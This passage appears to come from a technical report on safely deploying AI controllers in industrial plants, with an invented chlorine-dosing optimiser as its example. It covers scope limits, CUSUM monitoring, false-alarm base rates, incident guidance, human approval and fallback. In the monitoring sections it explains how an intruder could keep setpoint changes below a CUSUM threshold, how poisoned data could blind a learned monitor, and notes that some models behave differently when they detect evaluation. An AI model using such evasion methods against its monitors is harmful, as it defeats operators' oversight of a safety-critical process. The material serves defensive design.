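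The controller that Luo and colleagues tested had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the readings that would result. It generated up to 100,000 candidate actions every five minutes, all within the action constraints, and predicted what each would do to the readings. It kept an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the predicted reading, σ is the model's uncertainty, α sets the safety margin and u is the limit. This filter is part of the learned component, so it fails if the predictions are wrong. The building's own management system therefore checked each action again and could change it before it reached the equipment. If no action was safe, the controller handed the plant back to the existing rules, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

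Two newer examples come from industry announcements. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes AI control agents at a Saudi Aramco plant at Fadhili that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. Phaidra (2026), which sells cooling software, describes an agent that sends setpoints to liquid cooling systems in AI data centres, including some run by the cloud company CoreWeave.

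| Site | What the controller acts on | Reported result | Compared with | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Two valves on a distillation column | 40% less steam | Manual control | In routine use, according to Yokogawa |
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | About 30% better cooling efficiency | Performance before AI control | Unclear |
| University campus | Chiller plant | 9% less energy | Tuned conventional controller | Three-month trial |
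| Mixed-use commercial building | Chiller plant | 13% less energy | Tuned conventional controller | Three-month trial |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Acid gas removal | 10–15% less steam and amine (the absorbing chemical), about 5% less power | Earlier usage | Under evaluation in October 2025 |
| CoreWeave and another data-centre site | Coolant setpoints | Temperature overshoots 75–80% smaller | Tuned PID control | CoreWeave expanding use in March 2026 |

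The status of Google's system is hard to establish. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes DeepMind's models as deployed across Google's global fleet since 2016, but according to Gamble and Gao, the system only made recommendations that year. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not classify it as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, since it may use a different kind of predictive control. That doubt matters little for scope limits, which work the same way for either method.

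### Whether limits remove the benefit

The main objection to the premise about cost is that a learned controller is valuable because it finds actions that people wouldn't, and limits rule out unfamiliar actions. Liu and colleagues argue more broadly that adding AI to a conventional control system wastes much of the AI's ability to adapt. But even they call direct real-time control by AI "fraught with risk".

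The deployments suggest that AI tools keep a good part of their benefit under limits. Gamble and Gao write that Google kept its AI within a narrower operating range and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. The savings still grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. At Yokkaichi, the AI moved valves in ways the operators would never have tried, although the plant kept its safety instrumentation throughout.

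None of these companies has published a comparison of the same controller with and without its limits, so outsiders don't know how much the limits reduce savings. The results also come mostly from the companies that built the systems, which are less likely to publicize failed trials. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be of little use in predicting what another site would achieve. The best evidence is Luo and colleagues' trial, which alternated daily between the AI and a conventional controller that engineers had tuned beforehand, and compared them in similar weather and at similar loads. The savings of 9% and 13% are smaller than the headline figures elsewhere, but the AI achieved them with all 83 constraints in the design.

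The same trial shows that limits can be too strict. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left the AI controller with no permitted action, or forbade actions that the conventional controller was taking safely. The engineers found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and relaxed the constraints with Trane's help. They describe the work as time-consuming, partly because the building managers had never had to write down their constraints so precisely.

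The savings were also smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was already near capacity and the controller had fewer choices. If other plants behave similarly, tightening the limits in extreme conditions would lose little of the savings. That would suit the water works, where the danger comes during a heatwave.

Phaidra's result shows the risk of copying limits from one plant to another. Its agent uses the servers' power draw to predict heat before the coolant warms up, which cuts the response time from between three and five minutes to under ten seconds. A step limit as slow as the chlorine optimiser's would eliminate that advantage, while a range limit on the coolant temperature would probably reduce it much less.

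A plant can estimate how much its limits would restrict a model before giving the model write access. The works could run the optimiser read-only for a year and apply the clipping rule to its 35,040 requests. If the rule changed 200 of them, or 0.6%, the limits would have almost no effect on most days, and an engineer could examine the 200 to see whether the model or the rule was right.

Whether limits are worth the cost also depends on how likely harm is. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) counts 57 publicly recorded cyber incidents with physical effects in heavy industry and critical infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Suppose limits cost the works $20,000 to design and maintain over ten years and would prevent a $2 million accident. They would pay for themselves if the chance of that accident in those ten years was above 1%. If 57 incidents a year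 were spread over 100,000 comparable plants, each plant would have about a 0.6% chance of an incident in ten years. Many of the incidents involved ransomware, which a setpoint limit wouldn't stop.

On these illustrative figures, the risk of attack alone doesn't justify the expense. That risk may be rising. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that the security company Dragos has found several groups studying how to disrupt control loops. But Waterfall and Dragos both sell security products, so a plant with a small budget could reasonably wait for better evidence.

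The case for limits is stronger once the works includes the model's mistakes, which no incident count of this kind covers. If the works estimated a 2% chance of the optimiser causing a $2 million accident in ten years, and the limits would prevent half of such accidents, the limits would break even. For a model that controls only a ventilation fan, the loss might be a few thousand dollars, and a simple range limit would be enough.

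## Monitoring an AI tool that acts on a process

Scope limits stop extreme commands, but the optimiser can still send poor requests within those limits. If it requested 0.9 mg/L every day of a warm month, each request would pass the checks. The water works would discover the problem only by monitoring, which means measuring the optimiser and its effects while it is in service.

### Four things to measure

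The works can monitor the optimiser's inputs (flow, temperature and chlorine readings) and its outputs (the setpoints it requests). It can also track the optimiser's accuracy over time. If the optimiser predicts the chlorine level at the farthest homes along with each setpoint, the works can compare that prediction with an analyser reading taken there 12 hours later. Finally, it can monitor the physical process, meaning the water and the pump, preferably with instruments the optimiser doesn't use.

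| Failure | Do the inputs reveal it? | Do the outputs? | Does accuracy over time? | Does the physical process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The optimiser mistakes a heatwave for a spring weekend | Yes, the water is warmer than in most training records | No, 0.8 mg/L is a permitted value | Barely, one bad day hardly moves a monthly average | Yes, at the far end by evening |
| Deposits in the pipes use up more chlorine | No, the readings at the works stay the same | No | Yes, over months | Only when the far-end level passes an alarm limit |
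| The outlet sensor reads 0.8 mg/L low | No | No | Yes, the far end has more chlorine than predicted | Yes, the pump adds 2.4 mg/L instead of 1.6 |
| An intruder on the server sends setpoints | No | Yes, if they differ from the usual pattern | Yes, after 12 hours | Yes, once the water has changed |

The faulty sensor can be detected only from the dose and the far-end level. The inputs don't show the fault because the PLC soon brings the sensor's reading back to the setpoint.

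Only input monitoring can warn the works before the optimiser acts, as a temperature check could have done in the heatwave. But unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to bad outputs, and a works that switched off its optimiser on every unusual day would lose much of the benefit.

Accuracy is the hardest of the four to measure, because someone has to know the right answer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. The barriers it lists include detecting drift and a lack of reliable data to check a model's answers against. Such data often arrives late, costs too much or doesn't exist. For example, if a technician replaces a bearing because a model predicted it would fail, nobody learns whether it would have failed.

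Rao and colleagues write mainly about generative AI and sort monitoring into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to its effects on society. None of the six covers a physical process. A plant can check some of its model's decisions with a chlorine analyser, which gives it an advantage over a company that runs a chatbot.

### Records, identities and thresholds

The inventory and logs that CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for in the joint principles should also cover anything that relies on the AI. At the works, this would include the PLC, which contains no AI but takes its setpoint from the optimiser.

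The agencies also want the logs to identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. If the works had given the optimiser a spare operator account, an investigator after the heatwave would find that "operator 4" had entered 0.8 mg/L and might spend a day interviewing night-shift operators who had not entered it. A useful log entry would record the time, the optimiser's own identity, the fingerprint of the model file, the three readings, the requested setpoint and the setpoint that the PLC accepted. If an operator clicked "approve", the entry should also name that person.

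At 200 bytes an entry, a log of the chlorine optimiser's 35,040 decisions a year would take up about 7 megabytes, so the works has no reason to keep only the six months of logs that the EU AI Act requires of deployers. An engineer would need more than six months of records to compare one summer with the last.

Logging an agent is harder because its record may include long documents and confidential plant data, and its actions may leave traces on several companies' machines. Rao and colleagues report that logs from distributed systems are often fragmented and that identifiers for agents are neither standard nor mature. An operator can give an agent its own account today, but a supplier's system that later receives the agent's request may record only that the request came from the operator.

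CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a standard for performance or safety. They give no figures. Their worked example is a maintenance model monitored for outliers in the downtime it predicts. This check would catch a sudden forecast of 400 days of downtime, but not a normal forecast for a generator about to fail. The agencies separately recommend performance indicators and regular reviews, which could reveal the missed failure afterwards.

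They also suggest tools that explain a model's decisions, but call it an open question whether such tools are good enough for OT. With a log of inputs and outputs, an engineer can at least rerun the same readings through the same model.

### The cumulative sum

The simplest statistical monitor raises an alarm when a single value lies more than three standard deviations (σ, a measure of ordinary scatter) from its normal mean. It reacts quickly to a large jump but slowly to a small, lasting shift. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations over time, so many small ones in the same direction eventually trigger an alarm.

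Let x be the monitored value and μ its normal mean. Each sample is first put on a common scale:

y(i) = (x(i) − μ) / σ

The monitor then keeps two running sums, one for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

C⁺(i) = max(0, C⁺(i−1) + y(i) − k)

C⁻(i) = max(0, C⁻(i−1) − y(i) − k)

Both sums start at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when either exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each time keeps ordinary scatter from accumulating. The max keeps each sum from going below zero, so a long quiet period can't delay a later alarm.

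At the works, x could be the difference between the setpoint the optimiser requests and the one a simple rule would give for the same temperature and time of day. Suppose this difference normally averages zero, with σ = 0.2 mg/L, and the works uses the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5. One evening, four successive requests are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 mg/L above the rule's setpoint. The values of y are 1.5, 2.5, 2 and 3, and C⁺ rises to 1, 3, 4.5 and then 7. The fourth request triggers the alarm, although none of the four differences is more than three standard deviations from the average.

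Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the size of the shift that the works most wants to catch. Among CUSUMs with the same false alarm rate, this choice detects that shift fastest on average. The usual k of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation.

The table gives the average number of samples before an alarm. The figures come from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, except for the row for a quarter of a standard deviation, which comes from JMP, a maker of statistics software.

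| Lasting shift | Single-value alarm, samples | CUSUM, samples | CUSUM, time at one sample per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 4.8 days |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 139 | 35 hours |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 9.5 hours |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 2 hours 36 minutes |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1 hour |
| 5σ | 1.0 | 1.7 | 25 minutes |

The textbook notes that many users run both because the single-value alarm is faster for very large shifts. The figures in the table assume that each sample is independent of the one before, but requests made 15 minutes apart tend to be similar, so a real works would probably get more false alarms. The works should test the settings on its own records before relying on them.

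The monitor can be made more sensitive just after the works installs a retrained model, when a fault is more likely. If both sums start at h/2 instead of zero, the average time to detect a one-σ shift that is present from the start falls from 10.4 samples to 6.35 (about 95 minutes). The average gap between false alarms shrinks only from 465 samples to 430.

When the alarm sounds, the same numbers give an estimate of the new mean, μ + kσ + σC⁺/N, where N is the number of samples since the sum was last zero. In the evening example this is 0 + 0.1 + (0.2 × 7)/4 = 0.45 mg/L above the rule. Some automated factories use this estimate to correct the process automatically. The works shouldn't do this, because a CUSUM alarm gives the size of a shift but not its cause, and the optimiser might be right and the rule out of date.

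### Limits and monitors need a common design

The monitor takes more than two and a half hours to detect a one-σ shift, but the rate limit allows the setpoint to climb from 1.2 mg/L to the maximum of 1.8 mg/L in 90 minutes. The works therefore can't assume that the monitor will raise an alarm before the setpoint reaches the maximum.

The comparison slightly understates how well the CUSUM performs, because a climb of 0.6 mg/L is three standard deviations and easier to detect. How much easier depends on where the works takes its measurements. If a broken optimiser requests 2.6 mg/L and the PLC clips the request to 1.3 mg/L, a monitor that reads the original request measures a deviation of seven standard deviations and alarms at once, while one that reads only the clipped setpoint measures half a standard deviation, which adds nothing to the sum. Because the limit protects the water but also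 hides evidence of the fault, the works should monitor requests before the PLC clips them.

An intruder who knew the step limit could avoid this by requesting only 0.1 mg/L more at each update. Ignoring scatter, C⁺ would then be 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3, 5 and 7.5. It would pass 5 at the sixth update, just as the setpoint reaches 1.8 mg/L. With a step limit of 0.05 mg/L, the alarm would come at the eighth update, with the setpoint at 1.6 mg/L and still rising. The lower limit makes the works somewhat less responsive on ordinary days but gives its staff a chance to act before the setpoint reaches 1.8 mg/L.

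The range limit should also depend on how fast the monitor is. A bad setpoint can last as long as it takes to detect it and respond, so the works should permit only setpoints that keep the water safe to drink for at least that long. If 1.8 mg/L were acceptable for an hour but not for a day, a monitor that needed ten hours would be too slow for a range that included it.

Taking a chlorine reading every minute would give ten samples in ten minutes, but readings that close together are even less independent than those taken further apart. The optimiser would also still make only one decision every 15 minutes.

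Control researchers have for some time treated the controller and its attack detector as one design problem. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) develops a controller and a CUSUM detector together. It also describes the basic difficulty of setting any detection threshold, which is that a small one causes frequent false alarms and a large one may cause the detector to miss attacks.

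### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector checks all 35,040 of the optimiser's decisions in a year. It wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones and catches 90% of the faulty ones, which sounds respectable. If five decisions a year are faulty, the detector raises about 350 false alarms and 4.5 real ones:

share of alarms that are real = 4.5 / (4.5 + 350) ≈ 0.013

About one alarm in 80 is real. Staff would get roughly one alarm a day and could go weeks without a real one. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones, and this calculation shows why. The low share of real alarms is due far more to the rarity of faults than to the quality of the detector. Catching every fault would add only one real alarm every two years. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one sound decision in 7,800.

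The calculation treats each fault as a single decision. A real fault often lasts for hours, so the works could wait for three flags in a row. If false flags were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28 years, and the detector would still have a 73% chance of flagging a lasting fault at each of the first three decisions. But false flags aren't independent, because a dirty sensor or a public holiday can set off a run of them. The works would have to check the plant's own logs to find out how often that happens.

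The CUSUM also depends on faults persisting. It raises one false alarm per 465 samples, or about 75 a year. If it also catches five lasting faults a year, about one alarm in 16 is real.

Whether 75 false alarms a year are too many depends on what happens after each one. If every alarm made the PLC hold a fixed 1.2 mg/L for four hours, the optimiser would be out of use for 300 hours a year, or 3.4% of the time. A works could easily accept that, but the same number of false alarms would be much harder to accept in a process that has to stop whenever the AI does.

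### Detectors on test beds

Researchers test process-based detectors on small plants that they can safely attack. Two of the best known, SWaT and WADI, belong to iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes both. SWaT treats water in six stages, and its records cover seven days of normal running and four days with attacks. WADI distributes water, and its records cover 14 normal days and two with attacks. Another test plant, HAI, combines real equipment with a simulated power station.

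Attacks are far more common on these test beds than faults at a working plant. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) gives the share of attacks in each data set. The last column below shows the result of applying the detector from the example above, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, to each share.

| Setting | Share of data that is abnormal | Share of alarms that would be real |
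|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 12.1% | 93% |
| WADI | 5.8% | 85% |
| HAI | 4.0% | 79% |
| Invented water works | 0.014% | 1.3% |

The same detector would look excellent on SWaT and nearly useless at the works. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how many false alarms the detector raises per week at a plant that is not under attack.

Actual detectors perform similarly to the hypothetical one. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.832 on SWaT, where 1 is perfect. The detector found slightly under 77% of the attack data. If the study scored each reading separately, those two figures imply that about nine alarms in ten were real and that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of normal readings. With the same performance at the works, only about one alarm in 90 would be real.

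The score on WADI was only 0.615, partly because three of its 15 attacks changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise. No detector that learns only from normal data can reliably detect such a small change from a single reading, though a CUSUM can detect the shift if it lasts.

Small differences between published scores mean little. Ozbek and colleagues point out that the ranking of detectors can change with the choice of score, the tuning and how researchers split the data into training and test sets. The test beds also contain attacks, not poor decisions by a learned optimiser, so the scores are only indirect evidence of whether a detector would catch the heatwave error.

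Plant staff seem to have modest expectations of their tools. Help Net Security reports that 18% of respondents to the SANS survey were very confident that their tools could detect and respond to an AI-enabled attack, and 55% were somewhat confident.

### If the monitor is also a learned model

A learned monitor may have the same weakness as the component it watches. Kim and colleagues note that AI used for defence can itself be attacked, through poisoning or inputs designed to deceive it. If summer records were edited so that the optimiser learned to underdose chlorine on hot days, a detector trained on the same records would learn that low chlorine on hot days is normal and would fail to flag the underdosing.

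Shared training data doesn't always make both models fail, though. If the records contain no heatwaves, the optimiser may perform badly on a hot day, but a detector trained on them will probably flag the day as abnormal. The objection is strongest when someone has corrupted the records or both models depend on one faulty sensor.

A language model that supervises another language model may follow the same planted instruction if both read the same data sheet. Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect an evaluation, so they may behave differently in tests than in service. A chlorine analyser at the far end of the network doesn't have these problems, because it measures the water and reads no text.

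A CUSUM is less exposed because it has few settings and an engineer can check each one. But μ and σ also come from records, which could be corrupted. Suppose corrupted data doubled the estimate of σ to 0.4 mg/L while the real scatter stayed at 0.2 mg/L. A shift of 0.2 mg/L would then count as half a standard deviation, and subtracting k would cancel it on average. The sum would reach the threshold only through chance scatter, which would take about 125 samples, or more than a day, instead of about two and a half hours. The works could guard against this by having an engineer approve μ and σ and by putting them under change control with the model file.

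### Changes too slow to notice

A test with a threshold won't detect a change that stays below it. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) describes the CUSUM as more sensitive to small, persistent deviations than tests on single readings, but the CUSUM can still miss them. An intruder who controls the optimiser's server can choose each setpoint exactly, with no scatter. If every request is half a standard deviation below the rule, y + k is zero each time and C⁻ never grows. The intruder could keep the setpoint 0.1 mg/L too low for years.

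How much an undetectable change of 0.1 mg/L matters depends on the harm it can do. With clean pipes, an attack that lowers the setpoint from 1.2 to 1.1 mg/L is nearly harmless, because the level at the farthest homes falls from 0.66 to 0.60, still above the target of 0.5. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) evaluates detectors in a similar way, by their false-alarm rate and by how much damage an attack can do without triggering them. An operator who finds that a hidden change could do serious harm needs a less noisy measurement or a wider safety margin.

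Slow drift differs because it doesn't stop at a harmless level. Suppose the deposits in the pipes double the chlorine decay rate over four years, and the works runs a CUSUM on the far-end level, which has a standard deviation of 0.05 mg/L. After about six months, the level has fallen by one standard deviation, to 0.61 mg/L. By then the CUSUM needs only about ten samples to raise an alarm, and the homes still have enough chlorine.

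That succeeds only if the works compares each reading with a fixed reference. Many monitoring tools update their baseline from recent data, which reduces false alarms. If this one updated its baseline every month, the fall since the last update would never exceed about 0.01 mg/L, and staff couldn't tell alarms for so small a fall from false ones. With a fixed reference, the works must allow for the season, because chlorine decays faster in summer. A simple alarm at 0.5 mg/L would be a sensible backup, because it doesn't depend on any estimate of what is normal.

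### Incident guidance for AI malfunctions

Once an alarm turns out to be real, staff need a procedure for responding. The usual US reference is NIST's SP 800-61, now in its third revision, but Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes it as guidance for cybersecurity incidents. If an optimiser underdoses a town's water and no intruder was involved, that is not a cybersecurity incident.

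NIST began to address this at a workshop on 14 May 2026. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of AI incident. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned data. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, such as operational failures in critical infrastructure, and would include the heatwave error.

NIST published its report on the workshop in November. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. It may also revise SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. The road map sets no deadlines. Part B is less certain than Part A, although the works needs it more.

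NIST, the NSA and CISA published a document on 16 October that sets out ten voluntary practices, but these are mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the operator's rules or safeguards. Unauthorised manipulation of physical actuators is one example. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

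The definition would cover an agent that rewrote a pump's program without permission. It wouldn't cover the optimiser's 0.8 mg/L, because the optimiser was doing its assigned task within its limits. It also excludes actions caused by planted instructions or a deliberate backdoor, which the agencies treat as instructed.

These distinctions help with writing reports but are of little use in the first hour of an incident. When the far-end analyser shows too little chlorine, nobody at the works knows yet whether the cause is a poor decision, poisoned data or a false temperature reading. In all three cases, staff should immediately switch to the fixed setpoint, then save the logs and the model file before anyone restarts the server. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an AI incident extends may shut down more than they need to. Its incident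 guide therefore assesses whether staff can observe an AI system's behaviour and contain it.

The saved records are more useful for some models than others. An engineer can feed the optimiser the hot afternoon's readings and get 0.8 mg/L again, but a language model may give a different answer the second time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop named this as an obstacle to investigations. They also said vendors and cloud providers may hold the records investigators need. Before connecting the optimiser to the pump, the works should have a contract that gives it the right to those records and requires the vendor to report incidents.

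## Human approval and running without the AI

Scope limits and monitors miss some errors that people might catch. In the heatwave, the optimiser's 0.8 mg/L was within the permitted range, but an operator who knew the weather might have refused it. The operator's chance to do so depends on what role the works gives people.

### Three arrangements

Under prior approval, no command from the AI reaches the equipment until a person accepts it, so the AI changes nothing if nobody responds. Under live supervision, commands take effect at once, and the AI carries on unless a person who is watching steps in to stop or reverse them. Under later review, a person reads the log and can change only what the AI does next.

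If the process moves too fast, the person's role becomes nominal. Prior approval requires a process that can wait for a proper check, and a person with time for every check that arrives. Live supervision can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the correction to work < time until serious harm

Later review is adequate only if any mistake since the last review is still harmless or reversible.

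The chlorine works and grid protection are near opposite ends of the scale. A protective relay detects a short circuit on a power line and triggers a circuit breaker to open, and the whole sequence often takes no more than about 100 milliseconds. A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on.

| Arrangement | Chlorine setpoint, every 15 minutes | Grid protection, in milliseconds |
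|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Possible, but 96 three-minute checks take 4.8 hours a day | Impossible, the damage comes first |
| Live supervision | Works if someone looks at the requests often enough | Impossible for the same reason |
| Later review | Fine for small changes, too late for a day of underdosing | Possible, but only to improve the next response |

Suppose an operator at the works looks at the optimiser's requests once an hour and takes up to 20 minutes to decide. A change at the pump takes six minutes to reach the outlet, so the chlorine there starts to recover within 86 minutes of a bad setpoint. An operator who waited for the analyser at the far end of the network would lose 12 hours. If nobody is on site at night, the time to notice may also include the time for a phone call and a drive to the works.

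An engineer has to judge a relay's behaviour beforehand, when approving its settings. That is reasonable for a conventional relay, because its settings determine what it does. Approving a learned relay in advance would mean trusting a model that nobody can test completely. It would be safer to have AI suggest settings for an engineer to check.

The works can apply all three arrangements to one tool. It might review setpoint changes of up to 0.05 mg/L the next day, supervise larger ones, and require approval for any setpoint below 1.0 mg/L in warm weather. This fits the SANS recommendation, reported by Help Net Security, that a person sign off safety-related changes, and staff would have far fewer than 96 changes a day to approve.

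CISA and ASD's ACSC advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and limits to how quickly AI systems respond. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person should step in.

The agencies don't define "human in the loop", so a plant could claim that either prior approval or live supervision satisfies the advice. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice, which is mainly a risk with live supervision, because the AI acts before anyone has looked. Prior approval therefore seems the safer reading, provided the person approving would notice a bad command.

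### How often people approve a wrong answer

People often don't notice when an automated aid is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, the student had to find its cause and order the right repair. The students worked in four groups of 14. One group had no aid, and the other three had an automated aid that diagnosed the fault. For one of these three groups, the aid also listed the actions to take, and for another, it carried them out once the student confirmed. The researchers told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it.

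The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly. Five of the 14 students whose aid needed only a confirmation, the version closest to an "approve" button at the works, accepted the error. The differences between the three versions were not statistically significant.

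Eleven of the 18 students who made the error had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The students who noticed that the aid was wrong spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it did not. In a follow-up experiment, five students made the same error after a complete check, and four of them couldn't correctly recall what they had just looked at. A log showing that an operator opened the temperature trend before clicking "approve" is therefore weak evidence that the operator considered it.

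The aids were still useful. When they were right, students identified nearly all the faults, compared with 91% in the unaided group. On these figures, an aid would improve overall accuracy unless it was wrong more than about one time in five. But approval at the works is meant to stop the optimiser's errors, and a check that misses 43% of them is a poor safeguard. HSE usually assumes that an operator fails to respond properly to a well-designed alarm one time in ten. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, whereas a bad recommendation looks like the good ones before it.

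The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If approving a setpoint takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, the works should expect too many approvals.

### Alarm overload

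Operators also have to judge the AI's advice while dealing with alarms, most of which may be false, as at the works. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. One group had on-screen procedures, and the other also had an AI that predicted failures and recommended control values.

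The group with AI reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms. The two groups did about equally well at bringing the plant back to normal, but the AI group scored lower on overall performance and on situation awareness (knowing what the plant is doing). Participants struggled to follow the AI's recommended values precisely when they were busiest, after a second critical alarm set off a flood of others.

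These results are only suggestive. Abbas and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and give group sizes of 23 and 25, which don't add up to 47. Their abstract also reports better situation awareness, which conflicts with their comparison of the groups.

### Would trained operators do better?

Results from students with a few hours of training may not predict how professionals perform. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the crews did not perform worse when something failed. This contradicts *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2013), which combined 18 studies and found that more automation improved routine work but made people perform worse when the automation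 failed.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the failure in the nuclear study was in a plant valve, while the automated procedures kept working. The study had only eight crews per condition, and its measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. Wickens and colleagues accept that their 18 studies included few real operators and that the question is still open.

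The reply is convincing on the main point. The nuclear study shows that good automation can help professionals deal with a broken valve, but not whether they would reject bad advice. Direct tests with professionals are hard to arrange. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) studied a machine-learning adviser for power grid operators, and its results come from a single pilot participant.

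### Measures that may help

Letting operators see the AI fail has the best experimental support. In their follow-up experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the version of the aid that needed only a confirmation. For half the students, the aid made an error at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of those 44 students accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. The difference was statistically significant, but the sessions lasted at most a few hours, so the effect might fade over months of correct advice.

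The works could keep the experience fresh by showing operators a deliberately wrong setpoint about once a month, with the PLC set to block it. This would also measure how well approval works. If operators approved four of the 12 false setpoints in a year, the works could roughly estimate that approval misses a third of obvious errors.

A warning alone seems inadequate, since the students in the first experiment had one. Asking people to carry out the AI's advice themselves did not significantly reduce how often they wrongly accepted it either, though it did help them keep their manual skills. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* tested a different measure by letting people acknowledge alarms in a simulated chemical plant with their gaze. This might save clicks, but a glance may not mean attention, since some of the students looked at contradictory readings without taking them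 in.

The joint principles advise operators to train staff with other sensors and to seek clearer explanations from the AI. This advice is sensible, but the agencies cite no trials of either measure with operators.

### Who switches the AI off, and how

The joint principles call for any process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, but they leave the handover to the plant.

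The works should first settle who may turn the optimiser off and back on. A monitor can switch away from it automatically at a fixed threshold, as in the Simplex architecture, but people need the authority to act when the monitor misses a problem. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned to ask whether they should switch back. In an emergency that call could delay the response, so any operator on shift should be able to turn off the optimiser without permission. It can then stay off until an engineer has found the cause.

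The operator also needs to know what is in control. A US aviation standard, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode and to report when it fails or degrades. The system must also allow manual override and not interfere with manual work. At the works, the screen could show "optimiser", "fixed setpoint" or "manual" in large letters beside the chlorine reading.

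A badly designed switch to the fallback setpoint can jolt the process. Suppose the optimiser has set 1.7 mg/L and the fallback is 1.2. If Kp in the PID formula is 1 kg of chlorine an hour for each mg/L of error, an instant change cuts the pump's output by 0.5 kg an hour, or about half. The PLC could instead lower the setpoint by 0.1 mg/L every 15 minutes, which takes 75 minutes. But if the optimiser has set 0.8 on a hot day, the operator should raise it to 1.2 at once, because a jolt to the pump does less harm than another hour of underdosing.

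A learned controller that commands the pump directly needs more care. The PID rule has to take over at the pump's present output, so the PLC must first set its integral term:

starting integral term = present output − Kp · e − Kd · de/dt

If the pump is delivering 0.8 kg an hour, the error e is a steady 0.1 mg/L and Kp is 1, the integral term should start at 0.7. If it started at zero, the output would drop to 0.1 kg an hour and the pump would almost stop. Engineers call a switchover without such a drop "bumpless transfer". They do the same when an operator takes over by hand, starting the manual control at the pump's present speed.

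The fallback value also needs regular review. If a plant kept its fallback at 1.2 mg/L after deposits had built up in the pipes, switching to it would replace one poor setpoint with another.

### Practising without the AI

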